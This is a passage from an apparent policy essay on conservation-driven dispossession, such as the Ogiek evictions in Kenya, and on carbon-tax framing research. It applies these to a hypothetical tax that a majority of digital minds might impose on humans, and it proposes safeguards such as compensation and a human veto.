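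Five years later, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled on reparations in *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v Republic of Kenya* (2022). It ordered Kenya to pay 57.85 million shillings for material losses and 100 million for moral harm into a community development fund. That is about 4,000 shillings, or roughly 30 US dollars, for each of the roughly 40,000 Ogiek in the area. The Commission had asked for 297 million dollars, more than 200 times the total award. The court also ordered Kenya to give the Ogiek collective title to their ancestral land and to consult them about projects there. It considered neither an apology nor a monument necessary.

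In November 2023 forest rangers evicted more than 700 Ogiek from their homes in Sasimwani and destroyed or damaged their property, according to Mongabay's *Kenya blames and evicts Ogiek people for deforestation, but forest loss persists* (2024). The evictions have not stopped the loss of forest. In June 2025 Ogiek representatives went back to the court to complain that Kenya had not carried out the court's orders. John Samorai, an Ogiek leader, told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard that the government had not obeyed even the simplest orders, such as publishing the judgments (*Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting to stay home*).

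The court found on 4 December 2025 that Kenya had not fully complied, but it has no power to punish a state that ignores it. The Standard's *Ogiek have little to celebrate as evictions, broken court promises persist* (2026) quotes an elder who calls conservation "an excuse" to displace the people who protect the forest. Kenya still has not paid the compensation. The Standard's *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* (2026) reports that the Treasury has drafted rules for the fund and will take comments until 15 December 2026, more than nine years after the Ogiek won.

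### Research on green grabbing

*Green Grabbing* (Fairhead, Leach and Scoones, 2012) defines its subject as "the appropriation of land and resources for environmental ends". Outsiders may take land outright or change the rules about who may use it, in which case residents lose their livelihoods without having to move. A resource tax would likewise leave people where they are but make it more expensive to stay.

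Oxfam reported in 2011 that more than 22,000 people in Uganda had lost homes and land to plantations run by the New Forests Company, a British firm that grew timber and hoped to sell carbon credits. The company denied evicting anyone by force. An ombudsman at the World Bank Group later mediated settlements with two of the communities. The Standard reports that some indigenous groups in Kenya expect to lose access to their land again, now that carbon-offset and restoration projects have made forests more valuable.

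Nobody knows how common such losses are. In *Eviction for Conservation*, Dan Brockington and James Igoe (2006) compiled nearly 250 reports on evictions from protected areas and found much of the evidence weak. Michael Cernea and Kai Schmidt-Soltau estimated that year that twelve parks in Central Africa had displaced more than 100,000 people. Bryan Curran and colleagues (2009), several of whom worked for conservation organisations, replied that there was little evidence of physical removals on anything like that scale.

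Part of this disagreement is about what counts as displacement. Cernea and Schmidt-Soltau count people who stay in their villages but lose access to the forest they depend on, while their critics looked mainly for people who had moved. Investment tribunals similarly have to decide whether an owner has been expropriated when they keep the title to a property that has become useless.

There is also evidence that protected areas can help the people around them. Robin Naidoo and colleagues (2019) used surveys of more than 60,000 households in 34 developing countries and found that households near protected areas with tourism were about 17% wealthier than similar households further away. They found no evidence that living near a protected area was harmful. But a survey of people who live near a park today leaves out anyone who had to move away when it opened. There can also be an average gain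 even when a small group loses everything, and a resource tax that benefited trillions of digital minds could produce a gain of this kind.

### Would people accept the tax?

Experiments support part of the premise, showing that the name of a charge affects how people respond to it. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products, such as two air tickets, one of which cost more because it included a charge for carbon dioxide emissions. Some participants saw the charge described as a carbon tax, and others as a carbon offset. Republicans and independents were less willing to choose the more expensive product when the charge was called a tax, but the label did not change what Democrats chose.

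Hardisty and his colleagues also asked participants to list their thoughts as they decided. The word "tax" seemed to make people who disliked taxes think first of reasons to buy the cheaper product, and the reasons people think of first tend to influence them most. Andrea Baranzini and Stefano Carattini (2017) found a similar effect in a survey of just over 300 people in Geneva, who were more favourable to a "climate contribution" than to a "carbon tax".

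These results suggest that people support a charge more when it is described in environmental terms and less when it is called a tax. The effect may be small in a real campaign. In Washington State, about 41% of voters supported a carbon tax in 2016, and about 43% supported a carbon "fee" in 2018. The two proposals also differed in how they would have spent the money, so the votes don't isolate the effect of the name. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor, 2023) estimates that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points, much more than the difference between the two votes.

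People also care about who loses. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre (2022) surveyed about 3,000 people in France after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. Most rejected a carbon tax that would pay the revenue back in equal shares, and respondents tended to overestimate its cost to them. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for a climate policy depended largely on whether people thought it would work, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether they would lose from it themselves. Explaining these points raised support in many countries.

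None of these studies shows how a digital majority would vote. Their participants were humans deciding on modest charges that they would share, whereas digital voters would be choosing a tax that cost each human far more than it cost each of them. The experiments did not test whether a green label makes people more willing to impose a ruinous charge on a minority. Emulations might react to wording much as their human originals did, but AI systems trained in other ways might not.

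The studies are better evidence about the humans who would pay. They suggest that people notice when a tax costs them money, and that many resist it even when they would gain overall. Human taxpayers would therefore probably notice the loss before long, even if the tax had an environmental purpose, but by the time they objected they might no longer have enough votes to stop the tax.

### Telling a sincere tax from a pretext

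A sincere environmental purpose justifies limiting damage, but it does not settle who should bear the cost. The Santa Elena tribunal accepted that Costa Rica could protect the land, but still ordered it to pay the owners. Permits for existing needs would limit energy use just as well as the tax and cost humans nothing. A government that chose the tax anyway would need another reason for imposing the loss on humans, such as revenue or equal shares. If it still cited only the environment, people would have grounds to suspect a pretext. Five signs can help them judge, though none is conclusive.

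A tax sincerely meant to correct environmental damage should have a rate close to the measured damage. Britain introduced its landfill tax in 1996 at 7 pounds a tonne for ordinary waste, based on estimates of the harm that landfill does. Governments later raised it far above those estimates to encourage recycling, and by 2025 it was about 126 pounds. Recycling is also an environmental purpose, so a high rate doesn't prove bad faith, but the government must explain what it is trying to achieve beyond covering the damage. At current levels of energy use, waste heat from clean power would justify a tax of about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so anyone proposing 5 cents would have to explain what the rest was for.

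The majority should also pay for its own uses. Kenya failed this test in the Mau Forest when it evicted the Ogiek in the name of conservation while granting logging concessions and releasing land to other settlers. A government run by digital minds would fail it too if it taxed energy for homes but exempted energy for computing.

Protection of basic needs is harder to judge, because a government may neglect them through carelessness. In 1993 the British government announced a value-added tax on household fuel, set at 8% from 1994 and 17.5% from 1995. Ministers said it would help cut carbon dioxide emissions, but they also wanted to close a large budget deficit. The tax applied from the first unit of heating, and at the same rate to coal, gas and electricity, although coal does far more damage. The government raised pensions and some benefits to soften the effect, but Parliament still voted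 down the rise to 17.5% in December 1994. The design looks more like a way to raise revenue than a climate policy. An untaxed allowance for ordinary heating would have made the environmental reason easier to believe.

Willingness to compensate is good evidence of sincerity, because compensation costs the government money. Costa Rica accepted that it owed money for Santa Elena and disputed only the amount. It also tried to have the area named a World Heritage Site, which suggests that it was sincere about conservation. But the company, a resort developer, waited almost 22 years for the award. A person who needs the money for food could not survive such a delay. Compensation for a tax on bodily needs would therefore have to arrive before the first bill, for example as free permits issued before the cap takes effect.

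People who bear the burden of an environmental measure should have a say in it. In 2016 Kenya's environment ministry declared about 13,000 hectares of land belonging to the Endorois, another indigenous people, to be a public forest. A Kenyan court has since cancelled the declaration and saved more than 18,000 people from eviction, according to The Standard's *Over 18, 000 survive eviction as court declares forest gazettement illegal*. The government produced minutes of meetings to prove that it had consulted the public. The judge found that only selected leaders had attended and that the ministry had gone ahead despite their objections.

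Even proper consultation would give humans little protection if a digital majority could then outvote them. The African Court's reparations order for the Ogiek mentions a stronger protection, the right to give or withhold consent to projects on their land. A comparable rule could let humans veto a tax on the energy, water and land they need to live, while leaving the majority free to tax any use beyond that.
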